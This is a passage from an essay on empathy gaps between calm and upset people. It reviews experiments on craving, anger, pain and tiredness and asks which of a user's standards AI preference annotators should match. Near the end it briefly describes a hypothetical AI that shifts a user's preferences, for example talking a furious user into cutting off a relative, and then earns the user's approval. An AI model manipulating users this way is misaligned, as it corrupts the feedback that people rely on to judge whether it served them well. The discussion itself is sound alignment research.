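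Van Boven and colleagues later repeated the exercise with 76 students and two objects, a chocolate bar and a highlighter. They expected larger errors for chocolate because people feel more strongly about it. Buyers underestimated owners' prices by $1.41 for the chocolate and $0.56 for the highlighter. However, the true difference between owners' and buyers' prices was also larger for chocolate. As a share of that difference, buyers' errors were 0.97 for chocolate and 0.81 for the highlighter, while owners' were 0.80 and 0.78. Stronger feeling increased the errors in dollars much more clearly than it increased them as a share of the true difference.

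All four values are above two thirds, the point at which the label flips in the quarrel example. They come from small groups, and there is no obvious reason why they are twice as high as the values for mugs. But they do show that a can exceed the value of about 0.4 found in the mug experiments when people make predictions about others.

### The buyer's agent as a stand-in for the annotator

The closest laboratory analogue of an annotator is a buyer's agent, who must guess what someone else wants and act on it. In the mug studies, Van Boven and colleagues gave each agent $10 on behalf of an imaginary buyer. The agent made one written offer to a randomly chosen owner, who had already written down the lowest price they would accept. The agent kept the rest of the $10 if the offer met that price and got nothing otherwise.

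| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $4.92 | $6.19 |
| Owners' average lowest price | $6.83 | $7.38 |
| Share of offers accepted | 19% | 25% |
| Most profitable single offer | $6.50 | $8.00 |
| Agents' average earnings | $0.75 | $0.93 |
| Average earnings if all had made that offer | $2.15 | $1.50 |

Agents in both experiments offered too little and earned less as a result, though the shortfall in earnings was statistically reliable only in the first. Eleven agents in the second experiment also said what they would have charged as owners. Their answers averaged $5.45, well below what actual owners wanted, and those who named a higher price made higher offers.

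Agents earned money by buying cheaply, so one who knew the owners' prices might still have gambled on a low offer. In a third experiment, Van Boven and colleagues asked agents directly what price they expected the owner to want. Agents without a mug guessed $4.90 on average, below the average prices of $6.83 and $7.38 in the first two experiments, from which the owners were drawn. Agents given a mug by the researchers made higher offers than those without one. This is better evidence that self-prediction drives behaviour towards others than a correlation would be, and it counts against gambling as the explanation.

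Like the annotator, the agent acts for someone else, has one chance to judge a stranger who is in a different state, and cannot ask that stranger anything. The agent also has a reason to get the answer right, as does an annotator told to choose what the user would want. An annotator told to report their own preference is more like a buyer stating what a mug is worth to them.

The agents found out whether they had failed, and those who made repeated offers for the same kind of object learned to offer more, although the lesson didn't carry over to a new object. Annotators seldom get the feedback that would teach them even this much. An annotator marks B and moves on to the next pair of replies, usually without hearing from the user.

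Annotators have two advantages over the agents that might make them more accurate. An angry user's message may say how angry they are and what they want, while an agent knew only that the other person owned a mug. Annotators also have no incentive to guess low, because they gain nothing if the user wants less. However, having just received a mug is a much milder state than fury, and an agent's error in dollars cannot be converted into an error in judging two replies.

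People who find out that their prediction was wrong may still misjudge why. After a failed deal, owners and agents rated the other person's greed as a likelier explanation (5.3 out of 7) than the effect of owning or not owning a mug (4.2). An annotator who learned that the user hated the calm plan might similarly decide that the user was unreasonable, instead of revising their view of what angry people want.

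### When the user seems unlike the annotator

In the model, people may also adjust a self-prediction by giving it less weight, instead of shifting it up or down, because they think it has little bearing on the other person. O'Brien and Ellsworth tested this at the University of Michigan in experiments described in *Polar opposites empathy does not extend across the political aisle* (The Jury Expert, 2012). In January 2011 they approached 120 students, half in a warm library and half at a freezing bus stop nearby. Each read about a hiker lost in winter without food, water or extra clothes. The hiker was either a left-wing Democrat or a right-wing Republican, and the students said afterwards whether their own politics were similar to the hiker's. In a second experiment, 141 students ate salty snacks with or without water before reading the same story.

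| Share choosing cold or thirst as the hiker's worst problem | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with dissimilar politics |
|---|---|---|
| Cold: student outdoors | 94% | 55% |
| Cold: student indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Thirst: student thirsty | 71% | 37% |
| Thirst: student not thirsty | 20% | 26% |

Students projected their own cold or thirst onto a hiker who shared their politics, but hardly at all onto one who did not. In *Projection of visceral needs*, Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) also found that thirsty people project their thirst, and that the extent depends partly on similarity.

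Projecting less does not necessarily make a prediction more accurate. The abstract of O'Brien and Ellsworth's *More Than Skin Deep* (2012) describes the students outdoors as overestimating how much others minded the cold, but the hiker was a character in a story, so there were no actual feelings to check their estimates against. The students outdoors may have understood the hiker correctly. If so, a difference in politics stopped them from using what they knew.

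A calm annotator is like the students who were indoors or had water. Those students gave similar answers whatever the hiker's politics (57% and 63% for cold, 20% and 26% for thirst). A calm annotator who sees the user as a different sort of person may therefore be no more accurate than one who identifies with the user. Perceived difference did reduce the influence of being cold or thirsty, so similarity would matter more for annotators who were upset themselves, because they would project their state mainly onto users who seemed like them.

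The experiments don't show what people rely on when they give less weight to themselves. Stereotypes are the usual suggestion, but O'Brien and Ellsworth point out that there is no obvious stereotype about which political side minds the cold more. There are plenty of stereotypes about anger, such as the belief that angry people need calming down, and they could push an annotator's guess further from what the user wants.

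### Do people overestimate feelings instead?

Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of future feelings, seems to contradict this. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people usually predict correctly whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but overestimate how strongly they will feel. Psychologists call this the impact bias, and researchers have found it in sports fans awaiting a result, students awaiting exam scores and people going through a break-up. If annotators make the same mistake about users, they would probably overestimate the effects of anger.

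Van Boven and colleagues reply that studies of the impact bias mostly concern how intensely people will feel, while studies of empathy gaps mostly concern what people will want or do. People may overestimate how bad they will feel because they fail to foresee how well they will cope. They may also fail to foresee how strongly they will want to get rid of the feeling, for example by refusing to dance.

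The same annotator can make both errors. They could rate the user's misery at 9 out of 10 when it is really 7, and still predict a D of +0.5 when it is really +2. Only the error in D directly affects the label.

Overrating the misery might still affect the label indirectly. If annotators infer what users want from how upset they seem, overrating the misery would lead them to expect a larger change in those wants, which would offset some of the empathy gap. The reply therefore holds only if annotators predict feelings and wants fairly independently. The dancing experiment somewhat supports this, because students' guesses about another person's thoughts did not predict the price they expected. But the students guessed how much the other person was thinking about being judged, not how bad that person felt. None of these experiments measured both errors in the same people.

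Some evidence for empathy gaps does not fit the division between feelings and wants. In the hiker experiments, students judged feelings, and the comfortable students gave lower ratings. Those indoors rated a politically similar hiker's cold at 5.5 out of 10, while those outdoors rated it at 7.8. Van Boven and colleagues also cite a study in which people who had recently ended a relationship underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day.

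They suggest that attention may explain the difference. People underestimate an emotion when the situation will keep drawing attention to its cause, as Valentine's Day does, and overestimate it when everyday life will distract them. This explanation fits the quarrel better than the division between feelings and wants does. At midnight the user is writing about the quarrel and thinking about little else, so a calm annotator is likely to underestimate the anger. By the next afternoon work and errands have distracted the user, and an annotator asked what the user wants then might overestimate the remaining anger. The annotator could then wrongly choose A, the reply that only acknowledges the anger, when the user would now prefer the plan.

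## What craving, anger, distress and tiredness change

According to Van Boven and colleagues, emotion changes a person's judgment in four ways. It changes what people attend to. Drug craving, for example, fixes attention on getting the drug and away from competing goals. Emotion also shortens psychological distance, so an event that someone feels strongly about seems closer in time, and a threatening object can look physically nearer. It changes how people interpret what they see. People who have listened to depressing music see more sadness and rejection in other people's faces, and people in a sad mood find smiles less genuine. Finally, emotion changes how ready people are to act. Anger makes people more certain of their conclusions and more inclined to act, usually against whoever angered them, while fear makes them want to escape and sorrow makes them passive.

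All four could affect how the user in the quarrel reads reply B, the calm plan. The user is thinking about what the sister said rather than the relationship. The insult feels recent, and the morning feels far off. The advice to open with something conciliatory sounds like taking the sister's side. The user wants to answer her now, but B's plan is to wait.

Van Boven and colleagues argue that people have little or no introspective access to these processes. The user finds B insufferable and does not notice that anger has made it look worse. This makes the effect of anger hard for a calm person to predict, and an angry person may be unable to say what the anger has changed. However, the experiments behind the four routes measured what emotions do, not whether calm people foresee it, so evidence of misprediction has to come from studies of particular states.

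### Craving

Smokers can underestimate a future craving even though they have felt many before. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) assigned 98 smokers to three groups. One group predicted, in a first session with little craving, how much they would value smoking in a second session, when their craving would be high. Another group made the same prediction while already craving. A comparison group attended only a high-craving session. The smokers who predicted with little craving set the value too low, while those who predicted during a craving did not. Cancer Research UK's *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008) concludes that smokers drastically underestimate their cravings between cigarettes, despite knowing them well.

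This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the researchers could compare each prediction with what the same smokers wanted later. High-school students in a survey also underestimated how likely they were to keep smoking. *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007), a doctoral thesis on the empathy gap, reports that 15% of students who smoked less than one cigarette a day expected to be smoking five years later, and 43% were. Among those who smoked a pack a day, 30% expected to be smoking and over 70% were. The survey is harder to interpret, because optimism or ignorance of how addiction develops could explain these figures as well as an empathy gap could.

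Opioid patients have made similar predictions with real rewards at stake. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues with 13 people taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. The patients chose between an extra dose and various sums of cash, to be delivered in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when asked just before a dose, while craving, and $35 when asked just after one. Their condition at delivery would be the same in both cases, so accurate predictions would have produced the same value.

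The projection formula gives a rough size for the error. Suppose that $60 is the true value of the extra dose to a patient who is craving, and that a patient who has just had a dose would value another one at x dollars. Then:

35 = (1 − a) × 60 + a × x, so a = 25 / (60 − x)

If x is zero, a is about 0.42, close to the published estimates for everyday tastes. As x rises, so does a. When x is $22.50, a reaches two thirds, the point at which the label flips in the quarrel example. Jarrett's article gives no figure for x, and medians from 13 people are imprecise.

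Craving might also make patients impatient. When the extra dose was available at once, patients who were craving valued it at $75, compared with $60 for the same dose in five days. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*, measured impatience separately. They asked 13 buprenorphine patients to choose between hypothetical amounts of money or heroin now and larger amounts later, in four sessions shortly after a dose and four when a dose was overdue. They fitted the choices with a standard formula:

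V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what a delayed reward is worth now, A is its full amount, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k.

| Delay at which the reward lost half its value | After a dose | Dose overdue |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 62 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Heroin worth $1,000 | 21 weeks | 12 weeks |

Patients whose dose was overdue cared much less about delayed rewards, including money. But impatience is a poor explanation for the difference between $60 and $35, because the cash in that experiment was due on the same day as the dose. Giordano and colleagues found no sign that deprivation made patients more impatient for heroin than for money, so impatience should have changed the value of both by about the same amount.

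Van Boven and colleagues cite Giordano and colleagues for the finding about the extra dose, but patients in the Giordano experiment were not asked to predict anything. That experiment showed how craving changes what people want. The evidence that people fail to foresee this change comes from the experiment with the extra dose. The same six researchers ran both experiments, each with 13 patients over eight weeks, so the same patients may have taken part in both.

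Sexual arousal is a similar kind of desire. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) recruited 35 male students at Berkeley, 24 of whom answered a set of questions both when aroused and when not, at least a day apart. Arousal raised most of their answers, scored from 0 to 100. For example, average agreement that women's shoes are erotic rose from 42 to 65. When aroused, the men also said they were more willing to do morally questionable things to obtain sex.

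Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that the men could not predict the effect of arousal, because they would otherwise have allowed for it when calm. That follows only if the calm men assumed they would be aroused in the situations described. A man who rates women's shoes at 42 when calm may be correctly reporting his taste in that state. The experiment is therefore good evidence that arousal changes what men say they want, but weaker evidence that they mispredict the change. Twelve of the men answered when calm, then when aroused, then when calm again. Their two sets of calm answers were statistically indistinguishable, but a modest effect of recent arousal could easily go undetected in a group of 12.

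### Judging someone who gave in

Annotators also read messages from users who have already given in to a craving, and they may form an opinion of these users as well as guess what they want. In *Evaluating Eve* (2007), Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld tested how a judge's own state affects such opinions.

In one study, 49 Amsterdam students watched a video of a man who mutters that he is starving and then eats four cheeseburgers in about three and a half minutes. Half of the students had eaten nothing for at least four hours and sat in a cubicle that smelled of hidden popcorn. The others had just had a full meal. On a seven-point scale, hungry students rated the man 3.35 on average, and students who had eaten rated him 2.79. Hungry students also reported less contempt (4.23 against 4.96), and experimenters who did not know which group a student was in saw fewer negative expressions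 on the hungry students' faces. Compassion and ratings of the eating itself differed in the same direction, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Nordgren proposes that people who are not hungry think hunger is easy to resist, so they treat the binge as a free choice and blame the man for it. To test this idea on people's judgments of themselves, a further experiment had 78 men recall a sexual act they regretted and then watch either an erotic film or a fashion show. The aroused men judged their own past act more leniently (3.87 against 3.06) and believed they had less control over sexual urges (4.01 against 4.70). When Nordgren adjusted for beliefs about control, the link between arousal and leniency weakened, though the result barely reached statistical significance. Alternatively, the men may have excused themselves first and then played down their control to match.

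If annotators judge users in the same way, their calm could affect a label even when they correctly predict what the user wants. For example, a user might write late at night that they have broken their diet again. An annotator who has just had lunch might favour a stern reply over a sympathetic one because the lapse looks like a failure of character.

### Anger

Some of the best evidence that anger changes what people want from an automated assistant comes from customers' complaints to a chatbot. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analysed 461,689 chats between customers and a telecommunications company's chatbot from 2016 and 2017. The chatbot had a name, a cartoon avatar of a young woman and a web page listing her likes and dislikes. Because every customer met the same character, the researchers could not compare it with a plainer one. Instead, they measured how much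 each customer treated the chatbot like a person by counting how often the customer used its name. They measured anger by the proportion of anger-related words the customer typed. Among angry customers, those who treated the chatbot more like a person were less satisfied.

These records alone are weak evidence. Customers rated only 7.5% of the chats, and a customer might type the chatbot's name out of exasperation after it had failed several times. Crolic and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for how well the chatbot had understood each customer. They also ran four experiments. In one, they varied both the customer's anger and whether the chatbot was humanlike, and found that angry customers were less satisfied with the humanlike version. Other experiments found the same effect on customers' opinion of the company and their willingness to buy from it. Customers who were not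 angry did not show this effect.

Crolic and colleagues think a humanlike appearance makes people expect more of a chatbot. When it falls short, angry people are more inclined than others to blame it and punish it with a low rating. Two of the experiments support this account, since the effect disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem and when customers expected little of it. Current assistants solve many more problems than the telecommunications chatbot did, so this effect may now be less common.

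Anger changed the relative value customers placed on two versions of the same service. This matters for annotators because such a change can affect a preference label. But Crolic and colleagues asked customers for their own views. They did not ask calm observers to guess what angry customers would prefer, so their results cannot show whether observers would have guessed wrong or by how much.

Direct tests of how well calm people predict angry ones are hard to find. Nordgren mentions having evidence of an empathy gap for anger but does not report it in the thesis. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices* lists experiments on thirst, craving, embarrassment, impulsive behaviour and social pain, but none on anger. One reason may be that ethical rules limit how angry an experimenter can make someone, whereas experimenters can induce bodily drives strongly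 and in much the way they arise in life, which is why Nordgren chose to study those drives.

Results for hunger or tiredness may not apply to anger in the same way. Nordgren suggests that empathy gaps for emotions could differ in kind from those for bodily drives, and cites research in which people corrected for a passing mood once they became aware of it. Tired and rested students did not manage to correct their judgments in a similar way.

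### Distress and pain

Pain can reverse a decision made calmly and for good reasons. Nordgren cites a 1984 study in which most of the women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds during labour. Women who had given birth before were just as likely to change their minds. Some labours are harder than anyone could have foreseen, but probably not most of them. These were real decisions about severe pain, so they are more relevant to users in great distress than anything experimenters can do in a laboratory.

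In laboratory studies, people quickly lose their sense of what pain did to them. In an experiment by Nordgren, 40 students memorised 12-digit numbers with one arm in water at about 5°C, while others kept an arm in room-temperature water. The cold lowered the average score from 6.40 digits to 5.54. The cold-water group then dried off, spent ten minutes on another task, and were told they had done badly. They rated possible reasons for this from 1 to 7, half of them with an arm back in the cold water.

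| Average rating | Arm back in cold water | Arm in warmer water |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water as a reason for the poor score | 5.40 | 4.42 |
| Personal qualities as a reason | 3.81 | 4.53 |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 3.75 | 3.05 |

The students whose pain had stopped about ten minutes earlier gave the cold less weight and blamed themselves more. They were also somewhat less satisfied with themselves, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A user looking back on a bad night could make the same mistake about their own behaviour.

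As in the gym experiment, at least one group must have been wrong, but nothing shows which. Nordgren had invented the poor score, so there is no true answer to how much of it the cold explained. Nordgren acknowledges this limit and adds that people in a hot state may overestimate that state's influence because it takes up their attention. The cheeseburger experiment has the same uncertainty, since there is no correct level of contempt for a man who eats four cheeseburgers.

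In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, Morris and Loewenstein later asked people to judge interrogation methods. In four experiments, people feeling even a mild version of the pain a method causes were more likely to call that method torture, or unethical, than people who were not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crossing the Line* explains that this creates a legal problem, because definitions of torture depend on how severe the pain is, and the people who decide what counts as severe are not in pain themselves.

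Pain from rejection or exclusion is closer to what upset users write about. Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald argued in 2011 that people also underestimate this social pain. In the quarrel, a calm annotator might see an argument about wording when the user feels rejected by a sister.

### Tiredness

Researchers have varied the strength of tiredness more carefully than that of the other states. Nordgren asked 78 students to rate, from 1 to 7, explanations for why a fictional student had studied less than planned for a test. The fictional student blamed tiredness, while the parents offered explanations such as a lack of motivation. Before the rating task, some participants memorised nine-digit numbers for 10 or 20 minutes.

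| Average rating as a cause | No memory task | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | 4.00 | 4.82 | 5.54 |
| Discipline, motivation and willpower | 4.78 | 4.44 | 3.56 |

The 10-minute and 20-minute groups both had reason to think of tiredness, yet their answers differed, which suggests that the memory task did more than bring tiredness to mind. Nordgren concludes that someone in a mild form of a state has trouble appreciating a stronger form of it, and suggests that a moderately angry person may be nearly unable to appreciate rage. The suggestion about rage is an extrapolation from an experiment on tiredness that used a digit-memory task.

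In a follow-up with 148 students, Nordgren reminded some rested students that the fictional student had blamed tiredness, and asked them to answer as if they were tired. These rested students still rated tiredness at only 4.05, compared with 5.08 for tired students who had been told not to let their own tiredness affect their answers. These experiments also appeared as *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*.

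Another of Nordgren's experiments comes closest to an annotator reading about someone's anger. In it, 102 students read about a mother who has been up most of the night with a teething baby. At a shop the next morning, she is five cents short for baby formula, the cashier refuses to sell it to her, and she shouts racial slurs at him. Some students had just done the 20-minute memory task and others an easy version. A third group did the easy version and were told to imagine being as tired as the mother.

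| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Tired | Rested | Rested, imagining tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the mother | 3.90 | 3.34 | 3.31 |
| Opinion of her behaviour | 2.73 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Compassion for her | 4.35 | 3.66 | 3.88 |
| Contempt for her | 2.74 | 3.41 | 3.37 |

Tired students judged her behaviour less harshly but still disapproved of it, with an average opinion well below the middle of the scale. Imagining tiredness made almost no difference to rested students' opinions, though it may have made them slightly more compassionate.

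The thesis reports how hungry students felt in the cheeseburger experiment, but gives no ratings of how tired they felt in this one. Memorising 40 strings of digits might have left them irritated as well as tired. The story was about someone losing her temper, so irritated students might have been lenient towards her anger instead of her tiredness.

Nordgren also asked whether any uncomfortable state would have the same effect. In an experiment with 149 students, some were hungry, some were tired and some were neither (the comparison group), and each judged either the mother or the man with the cheeseburgers. Tired students felt more compassion for the mother (5.13) than hungry students did (4.51), and the hungry students were close to the comparison group (4.34). Hungry students felt more compassion for the man (3.56) than tired students did (2.87), and the tired students were close to the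 comparison group (2.78). Being in a state seems to help people understand only that state.

As described earlier, students who watched films that aroused mild fear and anger predicted their own embarrassment better, which does not fit neatly with this. Fear and anger may have more in common with embarrassment than hunger has with tiredness. If so, an annotator's irritation might help them somewhat in judging an anxious user, although these experiments did not test that combination.

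The same pattern appears in research on interrogation, where judgments have more serious consequences. Tired people judged sleep deprivation more harshly as an interrogation method than rested people did. Even the tired group may have underestimated how bad it is, because prisoners endure far more than a night or a day without rest.

### Repeated experiments and reporting errors

Nordgren's main results have held up in some repeat experiments. The 149 students in the last experiment showed the same pattern of answers about the mother and the man as earlier groups, and the follow-up on the fictional student reproduced the original difference between tired and rested judges. However, one group of researchers ran all of these experiments, using students at the University of Amsterdam. O'Brien and Ellsworth's Michigan experiments about lost hikers are more independent. They found a similar effect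 of cold and thirst, but only when the students shared the hiker's politics. Nordgren's students knew little about the mother or the man, so it is unclear whether the effect would hold for a user who seemed very different from the annotator.

Several of the groups were small. In the cheeseburger experiment, hungry students and students who had eaten differed in their opinion of the man by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five takes more than 40 people per group, and this experiment had about 25. Small experiments that find a difference tend to overestimate it, so the true effect may be smaller.

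The thesis also appears to contain two slips. In the first experiment about the mother, students rated her higher than her behaviour. In the repeat, tired students seem to rate her at 2.82 and her behaviour at 4.04, which suggests the labels were swapped. The thesis also calls one difference in contempt unreliable but gives a p-value of 0.02, which would normally count as reliable. Neither slip changes the direction of the results, since hungry or tired judges were more lenient on both measures.

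Ariely and Loewenstein cite an earlier experiment in which men who had seen photographs of nude women gave themselves a higher chance of behaving aggressively to obtain sex than other men gave themselves. Similarly, Nordgren's 78 men thought they had less control when aroused. Both experiments support the general claim, but they used different questions and procedures, so they don't confirm the size of the changes that Ariely and Loewenstein found.

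Their data have limits that a repeat with the same design would share. All the answers are self-reports about hypothetical situations, and the volunteers knew beforehand that the experiment involved masturbation, which will have put some men off. Men who answered the same questions twice might also have guessed what the researchers expected. But 12 men answered while aroused before they had seen the questions, and their answers did not differ reliably from those of men who had first answered while calm.

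### Predictions for a calm annotator

None of these experiments used annotators or asked anyone to compare an assistant's replies. The following predictions are inferences from them, and the users are invented.

| User | What the user may want at the time | Reply a calm annotator may overrate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving: eight days without cigarettes, writing from a party | Something that helps in the next ten minutes | One about health in a year's time | People underpredict their own craving; craving makes distant rewards matter less |
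| Angry: charged twice by a phone company | The refund, or a blunt complaint to send | A warm, chatty one that does not settle the problem | Anger changes customers' standards; evidence about observers is lacking |
| In pain: failed an exam during a migraine | Recognition of how much the pain mattered | One about better study habits | People out of pain give it less weight as a cause |
| Tired: awake since four with a baby, has shouted at a partner | Understanding, and one thing to do next | A long one about managing temper | Rested people judge a tired person's outburst more harshly |

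The prediction about craving has the best support, because smokers and patients misjudged a state that they later experienced or had experienced many times. Applying it to annotators still assumes that people who mispredict themselves also mispredict strangers. In the experiments on pain and tiredness, people did judge someone else, but they mostly judged causes and blame. We would have to assume that an annotator who blames a user also chooses the wrong reply. The idea that a tired user wants a short reply is only a plausible guess, since none of the experiments measured what tired people want to read.

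The evidence is most incomplete for anger. A calm annotator who has read about the phone company may correctly guess that the customer wants a refund, since the message probably says so. The risk of a wrong guess is greater when the user's wish is unstated and changes with the anger. In the quarrel, for example, the user asks for help with a message to the sister and doesn't mention wanting to be heard first.

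If the other states work like tiredness, a mildly annoyed annotator should understand an irritated user better than a calm annotator would, but still not fully understand an enraged one. Being hungry or worn out at the end of a shift should help an annotator understand users in the same condition, but help little with other users.

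## Which of the user's standards a rating should match

A rating can be a misprediction only if there is a true answer to compare it with. When the user is upset, at least three answers could count as the true one, and a rating can match one of them but not another.

### Three candidates

Two of the standards a rating could match are the user's in-the-moment standard and their calm standard, as in the quarrel example. If the user could compare both replies while still upset, their choice would show their in-the-moment standard.

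The calm standard is the user's later, calm judgment of a reply they received while upset. This can differ from what they would want if they sent the same message when calm. For example, someone having a panic attack on a train might get a two-line reply telling them to breathe out slowly. The next day they may think the reply was exactly right, though they would have found it useless if they had asked about panic attacks from their desk.

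The remaining candidate is how well each reply would serve the user's interests as someone else judges them. This standard is precise only once we specify who is judging, what they count as good for the user, and over what period. A doctor who judges by how long the user lives and a friend who judges by how happy the user is could rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

Medical law draws similar distinctions for patients who cannot decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for the surrogate who decides on a patient's behalf. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate works out what the patient would have wanted if able to decide. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient, which traditionally means what a reasonable person would want. On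 the orthodox view, surrogates should use substituted judgment whenever they know enough about the patient, and best interests otherwise. The calm standard resembles substituted judgment, but developers can't simply copy that order of priority, because an angry user can usually still decide for themselves.

When a user is quarrelling with their sister, an annotator might favor the plan the user would choose when calm, which is to make peace. That rating matches the user's calm standard but not their standard in the moment. It would also conflict with a counsellor's judgement if the counsellor thought that making peace with this sister would harm the user.

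### The argument that calm ratings are mistaken

Written out in steps, the argument against calm annotators is:

1. The response is for the user.
2. The user is in a hot state.
3. That state changes what the user wants from the response.
4. The annotator underestimates the change.
5. So the annotator's rating is wrong.

A response is mostly for the user, but other people can have a stake in it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when developers optimize for the current user's satisfaction, effects on other people stay mostly invisible, and they call for constraints on harm to others. It is also unclear whether "the user" means the person while they are upset or the same person later, living with the consequences.

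An annotator has only the text to judge whether the user is actually in a hot state. People sometimes swear when they are cheerful or write politely when they are extremely distressed. If a worker invented the angry message for a dataset, nobody was angry, so there is no in-the-moment standard for the rating to match.

There is good evidence that craving changes what people want, and fairly good evidence, from the chatbot customers, that anger does too. But hot states don't change everything a user wants. For example, someone whose phone company has charged them twice wants the refund whether they are angry or calm.

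The claim that annotators underestimate the change is an inference from studies of snacks, mugs and cravings. It doesn't apply to annotators who are following instructions to report their own preferences.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. It needs a further premise, which is that a rating should match what the user wants while in the hot state. If the calm standard is the target instead, the annotator's bias can be an advantage. The projection formula shows how. Write H for the user's D in the hot state and C for the user's D when calm, with H larger than C, and suppose that the annotator's calm tastes match the user's. Then:

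distance from the in-the-moment standard = a × (H − C)

distance from the calm standard = (1 − a) × (H − C)

The two distances always add up to H − C, so an annotator who gets closer to one standard moves away from the other. With H at +2 and C at −1, an annotator with a = 0.4 misses the in-the-moment standard by 1.2 and the calm standard by 1.8. An annotator with a = 1 is as wrong as the model allows about the furious user and exactly right by the calm standard. That annotator is also better placed than the user, whose own choice at midnight would miss the calm standard by the full 3. (This treats the calm standard as identical to calm tastes, which the panic attack on the train gives us reason to doubt.)

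Van Boven and colleagues write in a footnote about end-of-life decisions that an empathy gap may explain why predicted and actual preferences differ, but that empathy gaps "do not imply which preference is correct". They also point out that the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. Giving treatment that a patient did not want may cause suffering, which doctors can relieve, while withholding treatment that the patient did want may cause a death. An annotator who doesn't know which standard to apply could similarly ask which mistake the user would recover from.

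### The case for what the user wants now

People often do not know what an experience will demand of them until they are in it. In Christensen-Szalanski's 1984 study of childbirth, women in early labour still preferred to avoid anaesthesia, but changed their minds as their discomfort grew. *Survey of the Factors Associated with a Woman's Choice* reports that many women arrived at a hospital in Stanford, California, with little desire for an epidural and then wanted one during labour. It suggests that women may be unable to make an informed choice until they have felt the pain, in which case the preference they held while calm was the mistaken one.

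A less flattering explanation, also given in the survey, is that staff may have been using epidurals by default to get women through the difficult part of labor. The women answered the questions after delivery, so faulty memory may have affected their answers.

Some women try to settle the matter beforehand with a birth plan. In *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics*, Burcher compares such plans to Ulysses ordering his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Burcher accepts that labour reduces a woman's ability to make and communicate decisions, but concludes that her clear choices during labour should still supersede the plan. An upset user who states plainly what they want has a similar claim to have that wish followed, and probably a stronger one, since most upset users have made no earlier plan to the contrary.

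One objection is that the consequences of a wish formed in a hot state outlast the wish. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients whose will to live was strongly correlated with transient pain, depression and anxiety, and they doubt that short-lived feelings should influence a wish with such long-term consequences. A defender of the in-the-moment standard can reply that distance also distorts judgment. Van Boven and colleagues also cite a survey about how much life people would give up for a better death, with less pain and more family support. Respondents under 40 would give up a median of 21.6 months, and those over 40 would give up nothing. The younger respondents may value different things, but they were also much further from having to make the trade.

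A user who looks back calmly on a bad night is judging it from outside the emotional state, as an annotator does, so the user's calm standard may also contain an empathy gap, between the user and their earlier self.

### The case for what the user would later endorse

The argument for the calm standard is that the user lives with the results. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, "They're probably just busy" comforts the user and would do well in a comparison of two replies. Over several weeks, such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, but raters who judge each reply on its own would never penalize them for this.

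*Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes this idea as reflective endorsement, the degree to which a person still supports the course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at some later time T. The answer depends on T, so a developer who adopts the calm standard has to choose a specific time. A user might resent a blunt reply at first, feel grateful for it a month later and have no opinion about it after a year.

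Women's later judgments about childbirth are also mixed. *The experience of giving birth*, a study of women in a French perinatal network, found that women who had an epidural had about 5.6 times the odds of a feeling of failure afterwards, while severe pain made no reliable difference. This favours the earlier wish to give birth without an epidural. However, *Quality of Childbirth Care in Women Undergoing Labour* found that women who had an epidural were more satisfied in the first period after the birth, and describes the literature as divided. Harder labours may lead to both epidurals and disappointment. A woman can also feel that she failed and still be glad she had the relief, so neither result directly shows what she would want to have happened.

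Time gives users new information as well as a chance to calm down. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate conversations with AI assistants at once and again about 44 hours later. In the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust changed 40 times, and 32 of those changes were decreases. One participant said they lowered a rating after a colleague pointed out that a workplace policy the assistant had explained was no longer in force. There is no sign that this participant had been upset, and most of the conversations in the study were about homework. To isolate the effect of calm, we would have to ask what reply the user would want to have received, given only what anyone could have known at the time.

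The reply may also change the person who later judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a user, Alice, who tells an AI to disregard her earlier requests and help her order fast food. If the AI influenced that change, and Alice would originally have found the outcome horrifying, her later approval is poor evidence that the AI served her well. An assistant that talked a furious user into permanently cutting off a relative might earn similar approval. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers aiming at what people would want if they were better informed, and finds that this deals with ignorance but doesn't settle what to do when someone's values really change. That problem rarely arises with anger that passes overnight, because the user's values are usually the same in the morning.

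The calm standard is also hard to apply accurately, even for people who know the person well. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs answered treatment questions about hypothetical scenarios. Surrogates, who were relatives or people the patient had chosen, predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the surrogates only had to predict what the patient thought about the situation from outside it. An annotator has to judge a stranger from a message. Choices about end-of-life care are unusual and difficult, so the 68% figure doesn't transfer to preference labels, but it is a reason not to assume that a calm person will know what another calm person would want.

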